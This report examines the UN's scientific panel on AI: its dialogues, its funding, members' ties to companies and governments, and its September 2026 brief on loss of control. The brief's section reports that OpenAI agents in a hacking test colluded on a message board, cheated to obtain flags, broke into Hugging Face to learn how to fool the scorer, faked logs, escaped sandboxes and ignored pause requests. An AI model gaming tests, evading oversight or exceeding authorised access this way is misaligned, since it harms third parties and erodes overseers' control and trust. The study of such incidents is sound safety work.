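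CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the summary recorded more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers, while FES's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* puts attendance at around 4,000. Attendance was good for a new forum that can't adopt binding rules. But López and Tammsaar also noted that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which is most of what governments would have to settle to act together. Around the time of the meeting, Ressa told UN News (2026) that the UN was the right place for a joint response and added, "Now the question is, will its Member States move?"

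### The 2027 report and the second dialogue

The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the Panel's next annual report is due to inform it. In October the President of the General Assembly appointed the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as its co-chairs. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) says they have a harder job than López and Tammsaar had. Besides running the meeting, they must hold consultations for governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These understandings will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

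Joris de Mooij, who wrote the Center's article, wants the new co-chairs to use the Panel's work as a guide in planning the consultations and choosing themes. They would need findings well before May to do that. If the Panel again publishes only five days ahead, governments will have settled most of their positions before its report arrives. The members could avoid this by publishing earlier or by issuing thematic briefs over the winter, but an earlier report would leave less time for the wider consultation with outside experts that they have promised.

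The members have also said they will consider the results of the Geneva meeting and are ready to take on "new tasks as set by Member States". Governments may therefore have some influence over which questions the Panel studies next, though not over its conclusions.

The members will also have to decide how to handle numbers that go out of date while they write. The figures in the July report ran through May 2026, a year before the New York meeting. If the doubling time of 4.6 months holds, the length of the software tasks AI can complete will have grown about sixfold in that year.

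## The September 2026 brief on AI agents and loss of control

On 21 September 2026 the Panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It is about AI agents that broke into another company's systems while OpenAI was testing them, and it describes the incident as one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one way people could lose control of AI. The brief is an "advance unedited version", so its wording may still change. The Panel released it early so that world leaders could read it during the General Assembly's High-level Week in New York.

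### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. The main outside account of the attack is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack.

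OpenAI had set the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by the IT firm noze, reports that the test's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way.

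On 8 July an agent stuck on its task left a message for others on a shared internal system, although OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, more than 50 agents posted within a few hours, and they soon found a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it. About 1,200 agents eventually used the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

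By then the agents no longer needed the answers. They had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the automated scorer would fail any agent that got its flag by cheating. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

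### The definition and the three conditions

The brief defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own, according to the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). Whether the July incident meets this definition depends on the word "reliably". OpenAI began stopping the agents' test runs on 19 July, after an alert led it to investigate. But the attack on Hugging Face had peaked about a week earlier without the company knowing, and people can't reliably stop something they haven't noticed. The Panel claims only that the main risk factors for loss of control were present.

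Bengio listed three such factors in the press release: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents were taking a laboratory test, but the servers they broke into belonged to a real company.

The Panel uses "misaligned" for goals that conflict with human intentions. OpenAI wanted to test how well its agents could hack the assigned software, but many of them spent days trying to make cheating look legitimate, and they attacked a company that had never agreed to be a target. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes extracts from the agents' written reasoning. In one, an agent noted that the attack was arguably unauthorised but continued because it might lead to a solution.

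The agents were capable of serious hacking. They found and combined previously unknown security flaws, divided the work among themselves, and gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers. By 19 July, agents had also taken control of a research cluster inside OpenAI.

The test environment made this easier because it lacked many of the safeguards OpenAI uses for public products, and OpenAI's system for monitoring agents' reasoning wasn't running. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled an outage that the agents also caused in early July didn't know how significant that was. OpenAI fixed the system and resumed testing within days.

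The conditions aren't independent of one another. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its model could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Task difficulty mattered too. About 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The environment therefore affected whether agents pursued the goal at all, as well as failing to block them.

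### Whether learning how the scorer works is a misaligned goal

The agents' behavior was misaligned by the Panel's definition because they broke into a company to find out how the test was marked, so that they could pass off cheating as honest work. Wanting to know how a test is marked is not wrong in itself, and students often ask.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) disagree in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the system did exactly what OpenAI had built it to do. In their view, harmful shortcuts were the logical result because OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal with no legitimate way to reach it and did little to enforce its rules.

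This explains well how the incident happened, but it doesn't show that the goal was aligned. OpenAI wanted an honest measurement, while its training had rewarded high scores, and "misalignment" is the usual name for such a gap. OpenAI itself found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the model's training runs, and that the training had reinforced it. A company's choices can produce a misaligned agent, so the two accounts are compatible. Tucker and colleagues' real disagreement is about where to put the blame.

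It is harder to tell whether the agents had "goals of their own", in the press release's words. OpenAI's training had encouraged them to seek high scores, even if it hadn't been meant to encourage cheating. Better evidence comes from agents that risked failing by ending their runs early to give the others information about the scorer. But agents that had already seen a flag obtained by cheating expected the scorer to fail them anyway, so some of these volunteers may have thought they had little to lose. METR's Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, gave the behaviour more weight. Writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) says that agents often helped one another even when it did nothing for their own tasks.

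Tucker and colleagues also object to inferring motives from text that a model produces. The brief says it uses words such as "goal" and "try" only as shorthand for observable behaviour, but they point out that it also compares the agents' reasoning to motivated reasoning in humans. Their caution is reasonable, because METR inferred the agents' motives largely from what the agents wrote. However, the agents' actions also support METR's interpretation. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they could produce any flag they needed, which would be odd if they were mainly looking for answers.

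The investigation had other weaknesses. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could redact confidential information. It had also cut off access to the main model involved, so the investigators couldn't question it. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also been involved in the incident, for much of the reading, and METR said it couldn't rule out that some of the model's analysis was deliberately false.

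### How far the agents' abilities went

The agents were much better at breaking into computers than at achieving their goal. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the attack didn't improve any scores. The agents also hindered one another, and at least one ignored requests to pause.

The agents' attempts at concealment were crude. According to Greenblatt, just over 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of an agent's actions, but the fakes the investigators saw were small tests and easy to spot. The investigators saw no successful change to the original logs between 7 and 13 July. The agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, but this is only partly reassuring because people investigating an incident would read the same transcripts. The press release warns that agents may conceal their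 actions but doesn't mention that they were mostly trying to fool the scorer.

The second condition therefore held in a limited sense. The agents could do real damage, but the incident didn't test whether they could keep going while people tried to stop them. Many of them stopped running at the same moment on 12 July. METR thinks an outside process shut them down, and it doesn't know whether they would otherwise have fooled the scorer.

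### What the brief says could follow

The Panel says severe loss of control is possible but gives no probability or date for it. According to Tucker and colleagues, the brief says that some experts find human extinction or marginalisation plausible, others think it highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate exists. The Panel does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable. It argues that the mechanisms seen in July could lead to more serious harm as agents get better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do.

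Cotra went further, writing in August that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thought that within another six months the leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. Some readers replied that OpenAI could simply have cut the test machines off from the internet. Both points may be right, since agents could still pose this risk at a company that doesn't take easy precautions.

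The incident is weak evidence for the press release's claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", because so many safeguards were switched off. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Although OpenAI had already improved that monitoring with the incident in mind, the estimate suggests that ordinary precautions would have helped a great deal.

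One safeguard did fail while in use: the agents escaped from the isolated virtual computers they worked on, which OpenAI had tested. The Panel accepts that the immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity, but it worries more that future agents will understand their safeguards and plan around them. It can't tell from this case whether they will, because most of the safeguards were missing.

### Lessons from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity

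The brief reviews practices from other risky fields as options for governments. In the press release, Panel member Qinghua Lu names aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, and lists incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards. The Panel's web page mentions nuclear power instead of medicine.

Incident reporting is probably the most useful of these for the UN to consider. The Panel points out that no single company or country sees enough failures to spot every pattern. METR had already called for systematic logging and independent investigations about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had also documented dozens of other incidents at the major AI companies.

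A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. METR had far less access during its visit. No independent body has investigated the events of 19 July, when agents took over a cluster inside OpenAI.

Layered safeguards work when one layer is likely to catch what another misses. An AI agent may learn about several safeguards and look for a way past them all, unlike metal fatigue in an aircraft, which doesn't adapt to the inspection schedule. Lu also warns that existing practices may not be enough, because agents are becoming more capable, more autonomous and harder to monitor.

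The brief also considers legal liability, which would make companies pay for the harm they cause and could lead insurers to demand better precautions. It notes that courts may struggle to decide what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses could be too big for one company to pay. Tucker and colleagues think liability is already a sufficient basis for action and deserved more attention than technical fixes. Their case is strong for this incident, where the victim and the company responsible are both known, but liability is less useful against a disaster that would bankrupt the company.

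### The brief as an early warning

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before the brief |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message for others during training | 132 |
| 1 July | The Panel's preliminary report says nothing guarantees that agents will follow instructions | 82 |
| 13 July | Activity on the message board drops sharply | 70 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its agents attacked Hugging Face | 62 |
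| 5 August | OpenAI describes the message board at a security conference | 47 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | 26 |

The brief came out ten weeks after the attack died down and almost nine weeks after OpenAI accepted responsibility. That was quick for forty unpaid people who have to agree on a text, but too late to alert anyone to the incident, which OpenAI had called a "warning shot" in August. The Panel had given a general early warning in its preliminary report, which it published while OpenAI's agents were already breaking out of their restrictions.

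Waiting did help with accuracy. In July, The Decoder reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test, and Cotra assumed much the same before she saw the evidence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company at first treated the attack mainly as a security problem and only later as one of misalignment. If the Panel had raised a prompt red flag, as Rokach wanted, it would probably have got the motive wrong. But it could have issued a short notice in July that made clear the motive was uncertain, and a fuller brief in September.

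The brief set the incident beside wider research, explained why a failure at one company could matter to other countries, and gave governments an alternative to METR's 91-page report, but it added little to the facts. Foreign ministries may also give it more weight than a company's account of its own mistakes, because it came from a panel that all 193 UN members had helped create.

The press mostly repeated the Panel's strongest language. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, took the headline of its report, *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), from the press release. A UN News story, which Global Issues ran as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), made the brief sound like a recommendation, although the Panel had offered only options. This was an easy mistake to make, because Lu had said in the press release that "we need to adapt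 existing safeguards."

No government appears to have replied publicly to the brief. Diplomats had at least one chance to ask Bengio about it on 23 September, two days after its release, when he attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security. The Panel's briefs are also supposed to inform the Global Dialogue, which next meets in May 2027.

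## Whether the Panel is independent of governments, companies and the UN

Bengio told the General Assembly in June that the Panel was independent of "any company, government, or institution, even the UN itself". This is largely true of governments and the UN when it comes to the Panel's reports, because neither can change the text. But governments still have some influence over the Panel because they help pay for it and can end it. Independence from companies is harder to establish, because five of the forty members work for large companies that develop AI and the public can't see what interests any member has declared.

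### The dispute over a link to governments

According to CFR's Tony Oweke, the G77 and China wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the Panel on administration and governance. Richer countries opposed both this and a bigger role for governments in nominating members. The G77 and China don't appear to have asked for a say over the Panel's findings.

Ressa gave a different explanation in June, saying independence had been contentious because the global South knows best what it means to depend on systems it did not build and cannot inspect. That is a good reason to want independence from companies, which negotiators mostly agreed on, according to Oweke, but it doesn't explain why developing countries wanted governments closer to the Panel.

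A likelier explanation is that these countries have few other ways to influence such a body, whereas universities, companies and journals in rich countries shape AI research whether or not governments have a formal role. Developing countries make up about two-thirds of the UN's members and would have had the most votes in any council of states, so richer countries had a political as well as a scientific reason to oppose one.

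The developing countries did get more opportunities to be heard. The June 2025 draft provided for one dialogue a year between the UN General Assembly and the co-chairs, and the final text allows two. At the first, on 19 June 2026, several governments tried to steer the Panel. Russia wanted it to focus on "the interests of the global majority", and India asked for equal attention to AI's benefits. These requests came too late to have much effect on the July report, but they could affect the one due in 2027.

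The requests differed in how they would affect the Panel's independence. A panel can study AI's effect on jobs at the European Union's request and still report whatever it finds, but it would not be impartial if it served the interests of one group of countries, however large.

### The member whom Russia nominated

In February, Ukraine objected to Andrei Neznamov, the expert nominated by Russia, over alleged ties to the Russian government. According to UNRIC, Ukraine's delegate said that, "based on available information", Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank".

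Ukraine overstated Neznamov's position. The UN's list of members describes him as managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank, so he runs one area of the bank's work, not the whole bank. He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. But Ukraine was right that the Russian state controls his employer, and the state could use that control to put pressure on him.

The resolution doesn't exclude people with government ties, and other members have them too. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, Qinghua Lu works for Australia's national research agency, and Joëlle Barral served on a French government commission on generative AI. A scientist in Tokyo or Sydney can presumably contradict a minister at less personal risk than an employee of a Russian state bank. It is therefore reasonable to worry more about Neznamov, though because of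 the pressure he might face and not because of anything he is known to have done.

The United States made a broader version of this objection when it voted against the Panel. Its delegate warned of regimes that want to impose "controlled surveillance societies", according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The delegate may have meant China, Russia and Iran, which have four nationals on the Panel, one of whom works in Pittsburgh. Those four, out of forty members, could argue for softer wording, but they couldn't block a report under the sign-off rule.

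Some governments also talk about members as if they represented their countries. In June, Brazil's delegate said that Teresa Ludermir "embodies the broader approach that Brazil has consistently advocated for", and the United Arab Emirates and Poland expressed pride in their own nationals. Members can't control what governments say about them, but such praise makes it a little harder to believe that they serve in a "personal capacity".

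Bengio has financial links to the British government. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that in April 2025 the government announced a £720,000 contract for Mila, Bengio's institute, without competition. The first reason the government gave was Bengio's role as chair of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio also joined the advisory board of a programme that funds a research project he leads at LawZero. Kahl argues that even if each role is properly governed, nobody may be checking how the roles fit together.

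A government can be expected to pay an institute that works on its report, but the overlap matters to the Panel because its members relied on the Safety Report for much of their evidence on capabilities and risks. Bengio therefore co-chaired a panel that had to judge the reliability of a review he had chaired. Another member could have led that judgement, and the Panel could have said so in its report.

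### The climate and biodiversity panels

The UN has two older models for connecting scientists with governments, the IPCC and the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which reviews research on nature. The table draws on Oweke's comparison of both with the Panel.

| | IPCC | IPBES | The Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | Experts and governments | Experts and governments | The members, who also hear governments' views |
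| Who sets the rules | A plenary of governments | A plenary of governments | The members |
| Who writes the report | Experts | Experts | The members |
| Do governments review drafts? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who approves the summary | Governments | Governments | The members |
| Length of a cycle | Six to seven years | Three years | One year |

Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, which Tucker and colleagues call its "sharpest independence problem". The experts remain responsible for the assessment, but most ministers will read only the summary.

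The Panel did not need governments' approval to publish, for example, its finding that the United States and China have most of the capacity in the largest known AI clusters. Under the IPCC's procedure, American or Chinese delegates could have disputed the finding, asked for a different measure or tried to remove it from the summary. The United States opposes the Panel but would still have had a seat in any plenary of governments.

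The drawback is that no government is committed to the result. A country that has spent days arguing over a climate summary and then approved it can't easily call it unreliable a month later, but the United States or any other country can dismiss the Panel's report without contradicting itself. This probably matters more for AI because governments already disagree about who should be in charge of it.

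Speed matters more for reports on AI than for reports on climate or biodiversity. If the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every 4.6 months, it will double more than 15 times during a six-year IPCC cycle and almost eight times during a three-year IPBES cycle. A report that took that long would be mostly out of date by the time governments approved it.

The Panel could have had outside scientists review its work without requiring government approval. In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed that working groups publish drafts of their reports before completing them. Scientists outside the Panel could then have found mistakes. The members had little time for this before July 2026, but they could try it for the 2027 report.

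Tucker and colleagues wrote in July that it was unclear whether states could filter the Panel's reports. Formally they can't, because the reports don't need approval from anyone outside the Panel. Indirect pressure is harder to rule out, because members will know as they write the next report that its main readers can close the Panel a few months later.

### Members with company ties

Governments widely agreed that the Panel needed protection from large technology companies, but the resolution does little to provide it. It limits how many members can share an affiliation and requires members to disclose their interests, but neither rule stops a member from helping to assess their employer's products.

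The UN's list shows at least eleven members with past or present ties to companies.

| Member | Company | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Joëlle Barral | Google DeepMind | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation |
| Maximilian Nickel | Meta | Research director |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Microsoft | Leads its AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Silvio Savarese | Salesforce | Chief scientist |
| Andrei Neznamov | Sberbank | Managing director of human-centric AI |
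| Román Orús | Multiverse Computing | Co-founder and chief scientific officer |
| Awa Bousso Dramé | CoastGIS | Chief executive |
| Tuka Alhanai | Ghamut | Founding partner |
| Piotr Sankowski | MIM Solutions | Co-founder |
| Vukosi Marivate | Lelapa AI | Co-founder |
| Jian Wang | Alibaba Cloud | Founder, now head of a research laboratory |

The list leaves out some ties. It mentions Rokach's "entrepreneurial impact" but not the four AI companies he co-founded. It lists only Princeton for Dieng, but TIME also describes her as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. If she still holds that post, Google DeepMind and Princeton each have two people on the Panel, the maximum allowed. The resolution has no rule for counting somebody with two employers. Ressa co-founded a news company, Rappler, which has a stake in how AI changes the way people find information.

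Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies: Barral, Nickel, Abebe Tadesse and Savarese. He doubts that the Panel can stay free of industry influence, partly because some of these companies have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. Employees can also censor themselves to avoid trouble at work, even without an order from a manager.

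Company employees are worth including on the Panel because they know how companies build and test their systems, and can recognise a claim that no developer would take seriously. They are less useful for closing the gap between what companies know and what governments know, because their contracts probably forbid them to share their employers' unpublished results.

Four company employees can't outvote the other thirty-six members, but most of the drafting happened in seven working groups of five or six people. Two company employees in the same group would have made up at least a third of it. Under the rules, every member could read every draft, so the other members had a chance to object if they had time to read them.

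It is also hard to predict which way a tie to a company would bias a member. None of the members listed works for OpenAI or Anthropic, but Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Google has done the same in Anthropic. Google and Meta also compete with OpenAI. When the Panel wrote about OpenAI's agents in September, an employee of a rival or an investor would have had a conflict of interest, but the rival's employee might have welcomed a harsh brief and the investor's might have preferred a mild one.

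The preliminary report states that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, so it doesn't read as though companies softened it. All members accepted the report, including those employed by technology companies. This is only weak evidence of independence, since outsiders can't compare the published text with earlier drafts.

### Evidence that comes from companies

Oweke points out that companies pay for a large share of AI research, which directs it towards commercial uses and away from effects on society. The Panel reviews existing studies, so replacing its company employees with professors would not remove this bias.

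Tucker and colleagues found that the Panel's members were inconsistent about relying on developers. In their preliminary report, the members warn that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet the members' own claims about capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them.

flyingpenguin's blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* criticizes the sources for the report's claims about Anthropic's Mythos model. The report's box on dangerous cyber capabilities cites a page by Anthropic's own testers, the company's announcement of its Glasswing project, and a post by Firefox maker Mozilla, which took part in the project. The blogger calls this a "closed circle" of self-interested documents.

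The criticism of the sources is fair, but self-interested sources can be accurate. Mozilla knows how many bugs it fixed in Firefox, and the developers of OpenBSD could check whether the flaw in their system was real. Outsiders would find it harder to check how often Mythos failed, or how much help it had from people. METR's later investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also showed that leading models can find and combine unknown flaws. The Panel was probably right about the capability, but it could have stated beside each result whether the developer, a partner or an independent group had produced it.

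Tucker and colleagues also object that the report emphasises the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk, which match the research interests of some prominent members. They don't doubt those members' integrity, but they ask how the Panel ranked its subjects. The emphasis is less one-sided than they suggest, since most of the seven chapters cover matters such as health, jobs, rights and culture. Their request is still reasonable, because a scientist who has spent years studying a danger may overrate it without any financial motive, and a form about financial interests would not reveal this.

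### The Byline Times investigation

Four days after the Panel published its brief on AI agents, the British news outlet Byline Times published an investigation of the Panel's links to donors. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to people or organisations that had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

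Grant records or company filings can establish a tie to a donor. Showing that the tie affected a report would require separate evidence, such as a changed draft, a message asking for a change, or a pattern of lenient findings.

The kind of tie also matters, and calling every donor a "funder" hides the differences. A donor who owns shares in Anthropic and pays for a member's laboratory could gain from a favourable report and has a way to influence it. A foundation that once gave money to OpenAI, but owns no part of it and has no connection with any member's current work, has much less to gain and much less ability to influence the report.

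The UN's acknowledgement is less damaging than it sounds, because the resolution requires members only to disclose conflicts of interest, not to avoid them. Members may have broken this rule if they didn't declare the ties that Ahmed reported, but the public can't check those ties against the declarations.

The September brief shows little sign of leniency towards OpenAI, whose incident it presents as a serious warning. This doesn't rule out donor influence, because donors can also affect which subjects researchers choose. A donor worried about loss of control might welcome a brief on that subject, even if it reflected badly on an AI company. The Panel also had an obvious reason of its own to choose the subject, because the attack had happened two months earlier.

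### The UN's influence and the Panel's money

The UN can't reject the Panel's conclusions, so it has less formal power over them than over almost anything else it publishes. On 1 July, Guterres introduced the preliminary report and then left the co-chairs to answer reporters' questions, "in full respect for the panel's independence", according to UN Transcripts.

The UN has more influence over who writes the reports and what help they get. The Secretary-General recommends the members, and the resolution doesn't specify whether they may serve a second term. If they may, members who want one in 2029 will need the support of the Secretary-General at that time. UN staff also coordinate the secretariat, and people from the United Nations University helped with drafting, which gives them some influence over the final text even if the members have full authority to change it.

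The Panel's money comes from several places. The UN provides staff from its existing budget, and the preliminary report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that Tucker and colleagues describe as "rooted in technology-sector wealth". (Their own article appeared on Tech Policy Press, which discloses that it has received a grant from the Omidyar Network.)

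Tucker and colleagues found no amounts, no conditions and no split between cash and in-kind help. This may fall short of the resolution, in which the UN General Assembly asked for contributions to be public "in the interest of full transparency". That request was not in the June 2025 draft and first appeared in the General Assembly draft of July. Naming a donor doesn't disclose the size of the contribution or any conditions attached to it. A gift of $20,000 for plane tickets gives a donor much less influence than one that pays for half the Panel's meetings.

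Four Panel members are nationals of the three donor countries, with at least one from each. Spain also hosted the Madrid meeting and helped to negotiate the resolution. None of this suggests that the donors got anything in return, and the Panel would be worse off without them. But the Panel depends on donations from rich countries while warning about the concentration of AI in those countries. Tucker and colleagues propose a common fund, so that no government's money pays for a particular report. This would also make it easier for the Panel to do without any one donor.

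The members' unpaid work is also a kind of contribution. Being unpaid keeps them financially independent of the UN, but somebody still has to pay their living costs. Where their weekly meetings fell in working hours, their universities and companies were in effect subsidising the Panel, though the list of donors doesn't include such employers.

### The safeguards and the EU's questions

In June the European Union asked the co-chairs how they protected the Panel's independence, and said that "many members" had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. Ressa distinguished interest in the Panel's work, which she called healthy, from interference. She said that members disclose conflicts continually and raise any suspicion of undue influence with the others. She also cited confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for the people who support the Panel, and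 "strict limits on who can access our meetings and our documents".

| What the EU asked | What the co-chairs answered |
|---|---|
| How does the Panel keep members' employers and similar bodies out of its deliberations? | Limits on access to meetings and documents, and confidentiality |
| How does it manage conflicts of interest in practice? | Continuing disclosure, and discussion among members |
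| How does it avoid bias when it consults outside experts informally? | No direct answer, though Bengio said a system for consultation might follow |
| How does it settle scientific disagreements and report them? | Negotiation, with a right to record dissent |
| How does it tell governments that action is needed without exceeding its mandate? | It makes no recommendations |

Ressa's answer about access is hard to reconcile with Mila's statement that members of its community contributed to the preliminary report. Mila is the kind of affiliated body the EU had in mind. These contributors may have checked references or helped Bengio with drafts without seeing any internal discussion, which would be consistent with Ressa's answer. The Panel could settle this by publishing the contributors' names and tasks.

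In her answer about conflicts of interest, Ressa didn't explain what happens after a member discloses one, which is the most important step. Suppose a member owns shares in a company that designs AI chips, and a working group is writing about the concentration of the chip industry. After declaring the shares, the member could stay silent, keep writing, or leave that passage to someone else. Ressa didn't mention a rule requiring the member to leave it to someone else, or a committee that would decide.

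Negotiators made disclosure compulsory again in July 2025, but they may also have narrowed it. The June draft covered "all actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest". The final text refers to "all conflicts of interest", including interests that "may affect impartiality or independence". A member could decide that a merely perceived conflict no longer counts, though a cautious one would read the two phrases the same way.

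The declarations don't appear to be public. The resolution doesn't require anyone to publish them, the UN's list of members doesn't include them, and Tucker and colleagues found none in the preliminary report. Other scientific bodies have different practices. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its authors' declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

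The Panel's secrecy is therefore unusual only because no known committee reviews the declarations. Outsiders have to trust both what members declare and how their colleagues respond. Ressa said members were "very transparent" about undue influence "among the panel", which helps the other thirty-nine members judge a colleague but doesn't help outsiders.

Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish full declarations for every member and to set up a standing committee with rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion. Publication could deter a few good scientists who may want to keep their finances private, and members who already face harassment could face more. The Panel could limit these risks by publishing only members' jobs, research funding and holdings in AI companies, and leaving family matters to the committee.

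That would be a small amount of work for forty people, and published declarations would let governments concerned about the Panel's independence check it for themselves. The United Kingdom said in February that trust in the Panel's independence was among the "essential ingredients" of its legitimacy, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. In June, Pakistan asked for safeguards because large technology companies have such a large role in AI research, and Uganda wanted the Panel to remain "unswayed by competing national or commercial monopolies".
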